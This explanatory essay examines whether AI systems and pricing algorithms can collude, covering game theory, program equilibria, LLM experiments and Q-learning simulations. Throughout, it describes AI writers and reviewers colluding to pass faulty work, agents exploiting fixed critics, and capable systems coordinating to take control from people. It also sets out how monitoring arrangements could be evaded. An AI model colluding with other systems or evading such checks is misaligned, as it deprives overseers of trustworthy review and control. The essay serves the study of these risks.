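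With this table, a single mistake ends the collusion for good. If each firm has a 1% chance of accidentally pricing low in any round, the high prices last about 50 rounds on average. A table based on the last two rounds has sixteen entries, and firms using it can punish undercutting with two rounds of low prices and then return to high ones. As shown earlier, this punishment sustains collusion when the discount factor is at least about 0.76.

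Economic theory treats learning programs the same way as these tables. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) defines a pricing algorithm as a set of functions that take the record of past play and return the odds of charging each price in the next round. Even a program that learns constantly fits this definition, since one could in principle write down in advance what it will do after every possible history. The history-blind algorithms are the ones the paper calls non-responsive, meaning that they ignore the record. It calls them static if they also use the same odds in every round.

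A developer who wants a history-blind system has to control its inputs as well as freeze it. Some inputs describe the past openly, such as a list of competitors' recent prices or a log of earlier code reviews, while others reveal it indirectly. For example, a seller that can see its unsold stock can often work out that a rival undercut it last week. A developer can test for this by giving the system the same task twice, with different records of what its partner did before, and checking whether its answer changes.

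### Frozen weights and growing context

A language model with frozen weights can still learn a pattern or rule from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. If a seller pastes last month's prices into the prompt, the model can detect that a rival always matches price cuts within a day and base its recommendation on that pattern.

The same frozen model can be history-blind in one product and adaptive in another. Suppose a company uses a model to review changes to its software. If the company starts a fresh copy for each change and shows that copy only the changed lines, the reviewer is close to Drexler's checker. If the reviewer instead shares a conversation with the agent that writes the code, each new call to the model includes everything both have written. The writer can then offer to keep its changes small if the reviewer stops asking for tests. The reviewer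 can agree, check a few changes later whether the writer kept its side, and complain if it did not. Each step is a single call to a fixed function, but the shared history lets the reviewer bargain and punish, which a history-blind function cannot do.

Stored notes can extend collusion across tasks. Operators can wipe the notes, as experimenters have tried, but they also have to consider what the agents leave in their work. An AI reviewer can learn from a comment in a source file what an earlier copy agreed to, even if neither copy has a memory.

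Drexler's argument therefore applies to individual calls to a model, provided the developer controls the input, but it doesn't automatically extend to an agent that a developer builds by making many such calls and feeding the output back into the model.

### Coordination that comes from training

A function that is fixed and sees no history while in use can still take part in a coordinated pattern it learned in training. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) analyse how this might happen when two competing sellers ask the same language model what to charge. The sellers include no history in their queries, and the model's weights stay fixed until the provider retrains it, so each recommendation is the kind of decision Drexler describes.

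The profits depend on r, a number between 1 and 2 that measures how attractive high prices are. With r = 1.5, the profits are as follows.

| | Seller 2 prices high | Seller 2 prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 prices high** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **Seller 1 prices low** | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

As in the earlier pricing game, each seller does better by pricing low whatever the other does, in this case by 0.5.

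Cao and Hu describe the language model with two numbers. Its propensity θ is the probability that it favours high prices in a given round, and this preference is the same for both sellers. Its output fidelity ρ, which lies between 0.5 and 1, is the probability that a recommendation matches this preference. The sellers always receive the same advice when ρ = 1 and random advice when ρ = 0.5.

After each batch of rounds, the provider compares the average profit of sellers who received a high recommendation with that of sellers who received a low one. It raises θ if the sellers with high recommendations earned more and lowers θ if they earned less.

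Suppose θ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9. Both sellers then price high in 41% of rounds and both price low in another 41%. In the remaining 18%, one prices high and the other low. A seller told to price high earns 2.73 on average, and one told to price low earns 2.27, so the provider raises θ. With ρ = 0.7, the sellers' prices differ more often, and the averages become 2.37 and 2.63, so the provider lowers θ.

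The first of these comparisons is misleading. High recommendations are followed by higher profits because the other seller has usually received one too, but a seller would earn 0.5 more by ignoring a high recommendation if the other seller followed its own. The provider's rule treats the correlation between the two sellers' prices as an effect of the recommendation, so it can lead to high prices that are not an equilibrium of the stage game.

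Whether this happens depends on a critical fidelity,

ρ_c = ½(1 + √((2 − r)/r))

which is about 0.789 for r = 1.5. Below it, repeated retraining drives θ to zero from any starting point, and prices become competitive. Above it there are two stable outcomes, and the model's initial propensity determines which one it approaches if each batch is large. At ρ = 0.85, a model that starts with θ below about 0.154 ends at zero, and one that starts above that ends at about 0.846. In the collusive outcome each seller prices high about 74% of the time and earns about 2.74 a round, compared with 2 under competition. If fidelity is perfect, the model ends up always recommending high prices, whatever propensity strictly between 0 and 1 it started with.

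Sellers usually want consistent advice, so they set the model to produce little random variation, which raises ρ. Drexler similarly expects developers to prefer fixed models because they give stable results. In Cao and Hu's model, that stability makes collusion possible.

Retraining less often can also make collusion more likely if the provider collects more data before each update. Cao and Hu simulated retraining with θ starting at 0.5 and ρ = 0.85, running 20 trials for each batch size. The collusive outcome occurred in 15% of trials with updates after every round, 70% with batches of 4 rounds, 95% with batches of 16, and 100% with batches of 64. Small batches are noisy, and the noise sometimes pushes θ below 0.154, after which it tends to fall to zero. If a model starts well below that threshold, large batches instead make competition more certain. Cao and Hu suspect that real models start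 above the threshold because they learn from business writing that praises coordinated pricing, but the simulations didn't test this.

The result requires the model to apply the same preference to both sellers in the same round. If the model drew its preference separately for each query, the recommendations would be independent, high prices would always look worse by 2 − r, and retraining would remove them. Something must therefore link the two queries, such as both sellers describing the same market conditions. The result also assumes that the sellers follow the advice and that the provider learns, at least roughly, how much they earned. The work is entirely theoretical, so it shows how frozen functions could acquire a collusive pattern, but not that any commercial model has done so.

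A developer could cause the same problem by retraining a writer and a reviewer on whether users accepted their joint work. Reviews that reported no faults would be associated with success, because users accept work when they aren't told of any. The developer can avoid this by scoring each review against faults they planted or later discovered, as in Christiano's argument about critics.

### High prices without threats

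Collusion may need only one party that adapts. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices can stay high when one seller learns and the other never reacts to anything. Their result disproves the view, held by many economists, that prices stay high only if sellers threaten to punish undercutting or fail to maximise their own profits.

In the main model, the cheaper seller serves the whole market and sellers with equal prices split it. Buyers will pay up to 1, and prices are multiples of 1/k. Every equilibrium of a single round has prices of at most 2/k, so with k = 100, competition brings the price down to 0.02 or less.

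One of the sellers uses a no-regret algorithm. Its regret after T rounds is the profit it would have made with the best single fixed price, had its rival charged the same prices, minus the profit it actually made. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever the rival does. Christiano used the same type of guarantee to argue that a trained critic would report faults.

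The other seller could instead choose its price completely at random between 0 and 1 in every round. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale whenever the random price is higher, which happens with probability 1 − p. Its average profit is p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5, so it learns to charge about 0.5 and earns 0.25 a round. The random seller makes the sale when its price is below 0.5, which is half the time and at an average price of 0.25, so it earns 0.125. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, many times the competitive price, even though the random seller never reacts to the learner.

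Purely random pricing is not especially good for either seller. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated the best static odds numerically and found that they produce an average price of about 2/e, or 0.74. A short calculation shows where this number comes from. Let the static seller charge exactly 1 with probability 1/e, and otherwise choose its price so that the probability of exceeding any p between 1/e and 1 is 1/(ep). Whatever price p the learner chooses in that range, its average profit is

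p × 1/(ep) = 1/e ≈ 0.37

A tiny adjustment to the odds makes the learner prefer a price just below 1. The static seller then makes the sale whenever it charges less than that. Each seller earns about 1/e (0.37) a round, so buyers pay about 0.74 a round in total.

The theorem is more general than these examples. If one seller (the learner) uses any no-regret algorithm, and the other does at least as well as it would by pricing at random, then the average price stays above a fixed fraction of the monopoly price, no matter how low the competitive price set by k is. The learner also shares in the profits. Suppose the other seller earns an average of c a round. It must then charge c/2 or more in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds, so the learner could have earned at least c²/8 a round by always charging c/2. Since the learner has no regret, it earns at least about that much. Arunachaleswaran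 and colleagues prove only small fractions (the guaranteed profit from random pricing is only about 0.01 a round), but their numerical results are much larger.

This does not contradict the proof about history-blind players, because the learner's prices depend on history. Against a learner that charges just under 1, the static seller could earn almost 1 in the next round by charging slightly less. But if it kept doing so, the learner would lower its price and the benefit would disappear. Ordinary learning thus has much the same effect as a punishment, although nobody programmed one. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that the pair is an approximate equilibrium if the learner is of a slightly stronger kind, one that also has no regret about any systematic substitution of one price for another. This means that neither seller could gain much by switching to any other algorithm, including one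 that makes threats.

Two sellers that both learn may compete on price even where a learner and a static seller would not. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices eventually become competitive if both sellers use common no-regret algorithms that favour whichever price has done best on average so far. Their bound on how long this takes includes a factor of k³ᵏ, which is about 10⁷⁸ when k = 20. Actual convergence may be far quicker, but the bound is too large to guarantee it within a practical time.

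It is debatable whether the static seller is colluding. A random-number generator does not cooperate with anybody, and the arrangement lacks the rewards and punishments that Harrington's definition requires. A firm that chose the odds to keep its rival's prices up would be colluding in a more ordinary sense, with the fixed function as its tool, although buyers would pay the same whether or not the firm had that intent.

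The theorem implies that when AI systems check each other, freezing one does not guarantee that the other will behave well. A no-regret critic learns whatever behaviour is rewarded against the writer it faces. If the reward depends only on verified faults, no fixed writer can make staying silent about faults more rewarding than reporting them. But if the critic also gains when the writer's work is accepted, it may learn to be lenient with some fixed writers.

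### Whether useful services would stay fixed

Drexler's argument about collusion is part of a broader forecast he calls comprehensive AI services. He expects AI to develop as many systems that each perform a bounded task, with no need for a single general agent. Developers who follow this path could keep most components fixed and restrict what those components see. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that developers would find this worthwhile. He argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

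People use the same mental abilities for most tasks and learn new tasks quickly. Part of Ngo's argument is that an AI system that could do this would be more efficient than a collection of services that developers have to retrain for each new task. He concludes that learning to learn is very important for AI and does not fit naturally into Drexler's account.

Language models so far support part of each view. Cao and Hu note that the main providers release major updates only every 6 to 12 months and that the core weights mostly stay fixed in between, much as Drexler expected. But the models are useful partly because they can learn a new task from their context without retraining, the ability Ngo thought would prevail. Developers can therefore easily keep the weights fixed, but they have a commercial reason to give the models plenty of history.

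Ngo also doubts that people can divide complex work into separate tasks. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he doesn't see how separate services for understanding and writing would share that impression. He expects systems that learn their own internal divisions to outperform ones whose parts have roles that people specify or understand. If he is right, keeping components history-blind would also be harder, because a developer who can't interpret the messages between components can't tell whether they record past behaviour.

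Ngo's most direct challenge concerns the service that coordinates the others. It would have to carry out and monitor complex plans, and he thinks developers would probably need to train it on arbitrarily long tasks. He accepts that many other services could be narrow and focused on the present. He guesses that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services too, in which case they would disagree about how well the divided system would perform.

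Some components in Drexler's own design need history, such as a system that monitors budgets and milestones, which needs a record of what the project has already spent and finished. His claim about single decisions fits the systems that propose and assess answers much better, and it may matter most for those systems. A company can let an agent remember months of work on a project and still have a fresh copy of a fixed critic examine each result, without telling the critic who produced the result or what earlier critics decided.

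With that arrangement the critic can't return favours or carry out threats, but the agent can still adapt to the critic. If the agent learns which reviews it passed, it can try different approaches until it finds a type of fault the critic misses, and a critic that never changes will keep missing it. This is exploitation rather than collusion, since the critic gains nothing, but the user receives the same faulty work. The company can hide past review results from the agent and periodically replace the critic with one trained differently, though each replacement gives up some of the consistency that made a fixed critic attractive.

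## Whether capable systems could coordinate without communicating

The proof that history-blind players compete assumes that neither player can see how the other makes its choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Drexler that very capable systems could work out how the other chooses. The two argued about this on LessWrong in 2022, after Drexler posted his revised list of conditions there.

Yudkowsky imagines twenty AI systems, all much smarter than people, that would each do better if they all cooperated than if they all defected. He thinks it is hubris to expect that people could get them to defect. Each system could simulate a range of minds that the others might have, estimate how likely those minds are to cooperate, and cooperate if the estimate is high enough. This requires no messages or shared past, so restricting communication channels and memory would not prevent it. People could not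 take part, because they can't predict the systems well enough to make their own cooperation depend on what the systems will do.

Yudkowsky grants that developers could probably keep weaker systems from cooperating, but doubts that those systems could do enough to protect anyone from the stronger ones that would soon follow. He also dislikes the idea of using an AI system to look for deception in others, because that requires reasoning about minds and deceit, and the system would need the same knowledge to collude. He would rather build one system that reasons only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts reasoning about minds.

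Drexler replies that Yudkowsky assumes the systems have goals. Drexler treats intelligence as a measure of how well a system performs a task, and he argues that a system can perform very well without wanting anything it could gain by cooperating. His example is a language model trained to predict text, which can imitate an agent with goals without being one. This example fits the models of 2022 better than it fits agents trained on long tasks.

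Drexler also argues that systems able to infer that others like them exist would infer that they face adversaries unlike themselves. Yudkowsky doesn't think likeness matters. He thinks the systems cooperate because they can predict each other, and that they can have almost any goals that aren't exact opposites. Drexler thinks that dismissing a whole class of designs requires something like a theorem, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect anyone to produce one.

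### Whether rival systems gain by cooperating

One commenter challenged the assumption that the systems have anything to gain. He argued that two systems with different long-term goals both want control of the same resources, so they are playing a constant-sum game, in which whatever one wins the other loses. Another commenter disagreed and wrote out the payoffs for a case in which two systems can either cooperate against people and then toss a coin for control of everything, or defect, after which neither survives.

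| Outcome | Payoffs in a constant-sum game | Payoffs if each cares only about winning |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 takes control | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| System 2 takes control | −1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Neither survives | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the constant-sum game, the coin toss is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 to each system, the same as if neither survives, so neither has a reason to cooperate. If winning is the only outcome with any value to a system, and all others are worth 0, the coin toss is worth 0.5 and defecting is worth 0. Even a 1% chance of control would then be better than defecting. The game is constant-sum only if each system's goals rank its rival's victory below nobody winning, and most pairs of goals are not opposed in that way. Yudkowsky endorsed this reply.

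The first commenter answered that the bottom row almost never happens, because somebody always ends up in control. If people compete with the two AI systems, exactly one of the three wins, so the payoffs always add up to 1. Even with a constant total, two players can combine against the third. If each starts with a one-third chance, two that eliminate the third can raise their chances to one half each. The commenter accepted that such alliances would form, but he expected them to be temporary and saw no reason why two AI systems should ally against people more often than one system and people ally against the other. Yudkowsky thinks they would, because people are too poor at predicting AI systems to be useful allies.

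Scoring writers and critics in opposition, as Drexler suggests, brings their game closer to a constant-sum one. They could still both gain outside those scores, for example if they could tamper with the records and give themselves both full marks.

### Playing against a copy

The theory behind Yudkowsky's objection starts with the prisoner's dilemma. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies multi-agent AI safety at Carnegie Mellon University, described a simple version in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). Two players each choose between raising their own payoff by 1 and raising the other's by 3.

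| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 when they could have had 3.

If both players are copies of one deterministic program and receive the same input, they must make the same choice, so both get 3 or both get 1. The writer Douglas Hofstadter used the name "superrationality" for the view that a player in this position should cooperate, and he held that the players need only know that they reason similarly. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) trace the argument back to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and call Hofstadter's version controversial. The standard objection is that one player's choice does not cause the other's, so each still gets 1 more by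 defecting. The economist Ken Binmore also objected that a rational player has to cope with opponents who reason differently, and he compared a player who doesn't to a bridge expert who blames his repeated losses on his opponents' incorrect play.

For players who accept Hofstadter's reasoning, cooperating can be the better choice even if they are not exactly alike. If the other player makes the same choice with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p on average and defecting is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. Cooperating is therefore better when p is greater than 2/3.

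People rarely face a near-copy of themselves, but companies routinely run many copies of one AI model. Drexler accepts that copies given identical inputs "collude" in the trivial sense that they give identical answers, including false ones. He also accepts that copies given different inputs might give false answers that support each other.

When one copy of a model writes and another reviews, their situations differ, so the reviewer can't mirror the writer's choice. But the model might still follow a rule such as "pass work that looks like mine". Suppose the writer gains 5 points from this and the reviewer loses 1. A model that is equally likely to have either role scores 2 points more on average by following the rule. However, the reviewer has to care about points that only the writer receives. One commenter worried that copies might care about each other's points in this way, and that nobody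 knows how to train a system to treat its copy as a stranger.

Drexler suggests several limits:

- Count all the copies of a model as one source of information.
- Restrict communication, so that copies can't coordinate on anything that requires new shared knowledge.
- Deny them a shared clock, so that they can't time their actions to coincide or follow one another.
- Rerun a copy from a checkpoint (a saved state) under altered conditions and compare what it does.

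Removing the clock blocks only plans that depend on timing, and a reviewer can pass work that looks like its own without a clock or a message. Reruns are more useful here because an auditor can show the reviewer the same work in several styles or under several names, restoring the saved state each time so that the reviewer has no record of the earlier tests. Counting copies as one source is the safest of these measures, since it works whatever the copies do, but then a second copy's approval adds no assurance. Drexler would use copies for some tasks and different systems as critics. He says many people define the alignment problem as making a single system, or a group of its copies, trustworthy, an approach he considers riskier than anything he proposes.

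### Programs that read each other's code

Cooperation in a single round does not depend on accepting superrationality. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that chooses for it, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing. He called a Nash equilibrium of such a game a program equilibrium. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had already found the simplest cooperative program in the 1980s:

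*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If both players submit this program, both cooperate and each gets a payoff of 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. The game is played once, and the programs store nothing and exchange no offers, although each receives the other's code.

The proof about history-blind players does not apply here, because changing one player's program changes what the other's program does in the same round. Punishment therefore happens immediately, rather than in later rounds as it does in a repeated game.

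Tennenholtz also proved that a set of payoffs can occur in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can reach it by choosing independently and each gets at least its minimax payoff (as stated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024). A player's minimax payoff is the most it can get when the others do their worst to it, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Unequal deals can therefore be equilibria too. If one program always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time, the first gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the second gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. Both payoffs are above 1, so programs can enforce this deal as firmly as an equal one, and the players still have to settle on one of the many possible deals.

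The theorem supports Drexler's use of opposed objectives. In a two-player constant-sum game, the players' minimax payoffs already add up to the total payoff, so the players gain nothing by reading each other's code.

Independently built systems are also unlikely to cooperate by running identical programs. Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so both programs defect if one has an extra space or states the same rule in a different order, as in "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate". This fits Drexler's preference for diverse systems. Later researchers looked for programs that respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written.

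### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues analyse a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs.

When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's choice. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this apparent loop. Suppose the axioms are enough to prove, for some statement P, that "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". The theorem says that they are then enough to prove P itself. A consistent system of this kind can therefore prove the quoted sentence only for statements it could prove anyway, which is surprising because proofs are supposed to establish truths.

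Barasz and colleagues credit the following argument to Vladimir Slepnev. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so if A has a proof, B is true. In the same way, if B has a proof, A is true.
2. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of A and a proof of B.
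3. Therefore, if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true. One can prove this sentence from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" has a proof.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof it was looking for, and both cooperate.

The programs cooperate only because they search for proofs of cooperation; mutual defection would have been just as consistent. If each program instead defected when it could prove that the other would defect, and cooperated otherwise, the same five steps would end in mutual defection.

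FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, assuming that the axioms prove only true statements. Its weakness is that it also cooperates with programs that would cooperate whatever it did. PrudentBot, a variant, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and other PrudentBots but defects against programs that always cooperate. Yudkowsky expects capable systems to be similarly selective and to exclude people, whose cooperation can't depend on an accurate prediction.

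A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, but Andrew Critch later showed that two FairBots still cooperate if each checks only proofs up to a sufficiently large length (recounted in Oesterheld 2022, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*). The more serious obstacle is that modern AI systems are not short programs, and Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their theorems imply that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in a single round, and answer "In a word, no, not yet", mainly because real agents don't reliably exchange their source code.

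### Cooperation by simulation

Running a neural network is much easier than proving something about it. A program could therefore run the other program and copy whatever it does, but if both programs do this, each waits for the other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the loop with a small random element:

*With probability ε, cooperate without looking. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and do whatever it does.*

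When two such programs meet, the first will probably simulate the second, which will probably simulate the first, and so on. At each level, the program cooperates immediately with probability ε. Eventually one does, each level above copies it, and both players cooperate. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or 19 when ε is 0.05. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the simulations serve as the rounds, and they all take place within a single decision.

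Suppose one player submits a program that defects with probability q, and the player gains 1 from each defection. Oesterheld's program runs its own simulation of this program with probability 1 − ε and defects if the simulated program defects, which happens with probability q. The first player loses 3 each time Oesterheld's program defects. On average, the first player therefore gains q and loses 3(1 − ε)q by defecting, so it doesn't benefit if ε is at most 2/3, the limit Oesterheld gives.

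The same method applies to the pricing game from the earlier sections. A firm gains 8 by undercutting a high price and loses 9 when its rival sets a low price, so occasional undercutting brings no net gain if 9(1 − ε) ≥ 8, or ε ≤ 1/9. More frequent undercutting does worse. Two sellers that can run each other's programs can therefore sustain high prices even if they meet only once, keep no records and send no messages.

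Drexler's condition about single decisions is therefore not enough on its own to prevent collusion. It removes the threat of punishment in later rounds, but systems that can inspect or accurately simulate each other can collude without it. Using fixed functions doesn't prevent this either, since every program in this section is one.

Using different methods does not reliably prevent coordination either. Oesterheld's 2022 note proves that FairBot and the simulation-based program cooperate with each other, and that PrudentBot also cooperates with them if its test allows for the small chance ε. Only the program that looks for exact copies defects against all the others. These programs use different approaches, but researchers designed all of them to cooperate in this particular game.

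Having more systems is a better barrier to coordination. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so at ε = 0.05 every simulation starts 1.9 more on average. By the tenth level about 600 would be running, and the process might never finish. For Yudkowsky's twenty systems, ε would have to be at least 18/19 to guarantee that it finishes, and the programs would then hardly respond to each other. Simulating one randomly chosen player doesn't always help, because the program can't distinguish an unprovoked defection from punishment of another player.

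Cooper and colleagues give every program the same sequence of random numbers, which they can all use to work out when to stop simulating. Simulation can then support any possible outcome of the game that gives every player more than its minimax payoff. Without the shared sequence, no simulation-based program can support every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem, though cooperation is still possible in many games, including some with three players. A developer could withhold shared random numbers for much the same reason it could withhold a shared clock, but systems that all read the same document might be able to derive a common sequence from its text.

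### What the systems have to know

The theorems assume that the programs have perfect access to each other's code. Oesterheld told Filan that if a developer deploys a system and discloses nothing about how it works, program equilibrium dynamics don't arise. Yudkowsky's systems would have to infer how the others work without such disclosure, and no theorem establishes that they could infer enough.

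How much is enough depends on the payoffs. Suppose that a system in the prisoner's dilemma thinks there is a probability c that the other party is a conditional cooperator, one that cooperates if it predicts cooperation and defects if it predicts defection. Otherwise the other party always defects. Suppose also that a conditional cooperator's predictions are right with probability a. Cooperating is then worth 3ac on average, and defecting is worth 1 + 3c(1 − a). Cooperating is better when

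c(2a − 1) > 1/3

If predictions are perfect, cooperation is worthwhile when c, the probability that the other party is a conditional cooperator, exceeds 1/3. The threshold rises to 0.42 if predictions are right 90% of the time and to 0.83 if they are right 70% of the time. Below about 67% accuracy, cooperation isn't worthwhile even if the other party is certain to be a conditional cooperator. Two systems might meet this standard fairly easily, but it is harder for a conspiracy that any member can expose. In a group of twenty, if each of the other nineteen systems independently has a 95% chance of going along, the chance that all of them do is only 38%. Systems that reason alike would do better, because their choices would not be independent.

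Each system also has to predict the other. Even a critic that predicts the writer perfectly has no reason to stay silent unless the writer's behaviour depends on a prediction of the critic. In Drexler's example of machine translation, the translator receives a text but isn't told who will check the translation, so it would have to guess from general knowledge. Besides withholding the partner's identity, a developer can prevent literal simulation by giving neither system the means to run the other. This matters when one of them is an agent with internet access, which could download and run the other if it is an open-weight model.

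Training may not produce systems that attempt any of this. One commenter on LessWrong pointed out that a system given a single question without context can't tell whether it is in training, where a false answer would lower its score. Deciding whether to deceive also uses capacity the system could use to answer correctly, so he expected training to remove the habit. Like Christiano's argument about training, this applies best to short tasks where the developer can recognise a false answer.

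### Language models in open-source games

Language models can read and write programs, so researchers can now test these ideas. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could predict a program's behaviour from its code. They gave models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84% when they also replaced every variable name with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that make random choices.

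In a second experiment, two Kimi K2 agents wrote Python programs to play against each other. The game was either the repeated prisoner's dilemma or collecting coins on a grid, where taking the other player's coins hurts that player. Each match lasted ten rounds, and each program received the opponent's current code as input. Between matches, the agents rewrote their programs after seeing the opponent's previous code and the results. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

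The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and converged on variants of tit for tat, which respond to past moves. Agents with cooperative instructions lost only moderately to the others. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the coin game, the plain score-maximisers always won.

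The prediction results lend some support to Yudkowsky's premise, since 84–88% would be accurate enough for cooperation in the calculation above if c were greater than about 0.5. But the models were reading short programs, and predicting another language model from its billions of weights is a different task. The matches are weak evidence about coordination in a single round, because agents that could use history mostly did. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested only two players at a time. They leave the case closest to collusion, in which two agents combine against a third, for future work.

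## Simulations of algorithms that learn to set prices

Theorems about repeated games and program equilibria describe which outcomes players could sustain, but not whether players would reach them on their own. Economists have studied this question with simulated sellers that start with no information about the market, send no messages and cannot read each other's code. Prices in these simulations often settle well above the competitive level. Researchers disagree about whether the sellers have learned to collude or have failed to learn to compete.

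### Q-learning

Most of these simulations use Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can be in (a state) and a column for each action it can take. The entry Q(s, a) is its estimate of the total discounted profit from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each round, it updates only the entry it has just used:

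new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit from the round, δ is the discount factor, s′ is the new state, and "max" is the largest entry in the row for s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far one result moves the estimate. Suppose α = 0.15, δ = 0.95 and the old entry is 6. If the program earns 0.3 and the largest entry for the new state is 6.2, the new entry is 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 5.89), or about 6.03.

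The program usually takes the action with the highest estimated value in its current state, but with some probability it picks an action at random. Without these random choices, it might never learn that an action with a low initial estimate is a good one.

A single Q-learner in a stable environment will find the best policy under certain conditions. When two programs learn at once, each changes the environment that the other is learning about. No general theorem guarantees that their policies will stop changing, or that they will be in equilibrium if they do.

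### Two sellers with one round of memory

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learning programs set the prices of similar products that each cost 1 to make. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, firm i sells

qᵢ = xᵢ / (x₁ + x₂ + 1), where xᵢ = e^(4(2 − pᵢ))

The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy neither product. If the firms compete in a single round, they each charge about 1.47 and earn about 0.22. If they act as a monopoly, they each charge about 1.92 and earn about 0.34. A firm that undercuts the monopoly price by the most profitable amount earns about 0.41 in that round.

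The programs choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The state is the two prices from the previous round, so each table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries. The discount factor is 0.95. At first the programs always choose at random. The probability of a random choice then falls steadily, to about 2% after a million rounds in the main case.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, ending a session when neither program had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 rounds. Sessions took between about 400,000 rounds and several million, depending on how much the programs experimented. A typical session of 850,000 rounds would last about eight years if sellers changed prices every five minutes, although profits start to rise much earlier.

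To measure the result, they used the profit gain

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π̄ is the average profit per firm at the end, πᴺ is the competitive profit and πᴹ is the monopoly profit. It is 0% under competition and 100% under perfect collusion. The average was 85% in the main case, so each firm earned about 0.32 a round. It stayed between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation. The two programs settled on one constant, shared price in only 28% of sessions. In the others they charged different prices or went round in cycles.

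### Forcing a price cut

Harrington's definition of collusion requires rewards and punishments, not just high prices. To look for them, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of programs that had finished learning and forced one in each pair to cut its price for a single round. Both programs then went back to following their tables.

The other program responded by cutting its price too, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. From a shared price of 1.78, the other program dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. The forced cut reduced the discounted profits of the program that made it by 3–4% on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the forced cut was small, both programs then charged even less than the forced price. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as a punishment but would be hard to explain if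 prices were just drifting back to a resting point.

This punishment is milder than grim trigger, which never appeared because the first experimental price cut would have ended the high prices.

Calvano and colleagues also calculated how well each program was responding to its rival. In about half of the sessions in the main case, neither program could improve on its behaviour in the states the two reached, and the average loss from imperfect responses was 0.2%. The researchers consider this important because a firm would probably replace a program that made large mistakes.

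### More firms, less patience and no memory

The profit gain fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four. Part of the fall may come from poorer learning, because the table grows from 3,375 entries to about 50,000 and then to more than 750,000. With more experimentation, three firms reached about 75%. These results weakly support Drexler's view that having more actors hinders collusion.

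Patience, measured by the discount factor, had a larger effect. Grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price in this market at discount factors above about 0.4, and at 0.35 the profit gain was only 16%. A gain of up to 12% could come from the coarse price grid, which may not contain the exact competitive price. Oddly, the gain rose a little as the discount factor fell further, perhaps because the discount factor also affects how fast the programs learn.

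When the programs could not see the previous round's prices, they earned only slightly more than would be expected from the grid of allowed prices. Calvano and colleagues conclude that the programs compete when competition is the only equilibrium, so the high prices in the other simulations must come from more sophisticated strategies.

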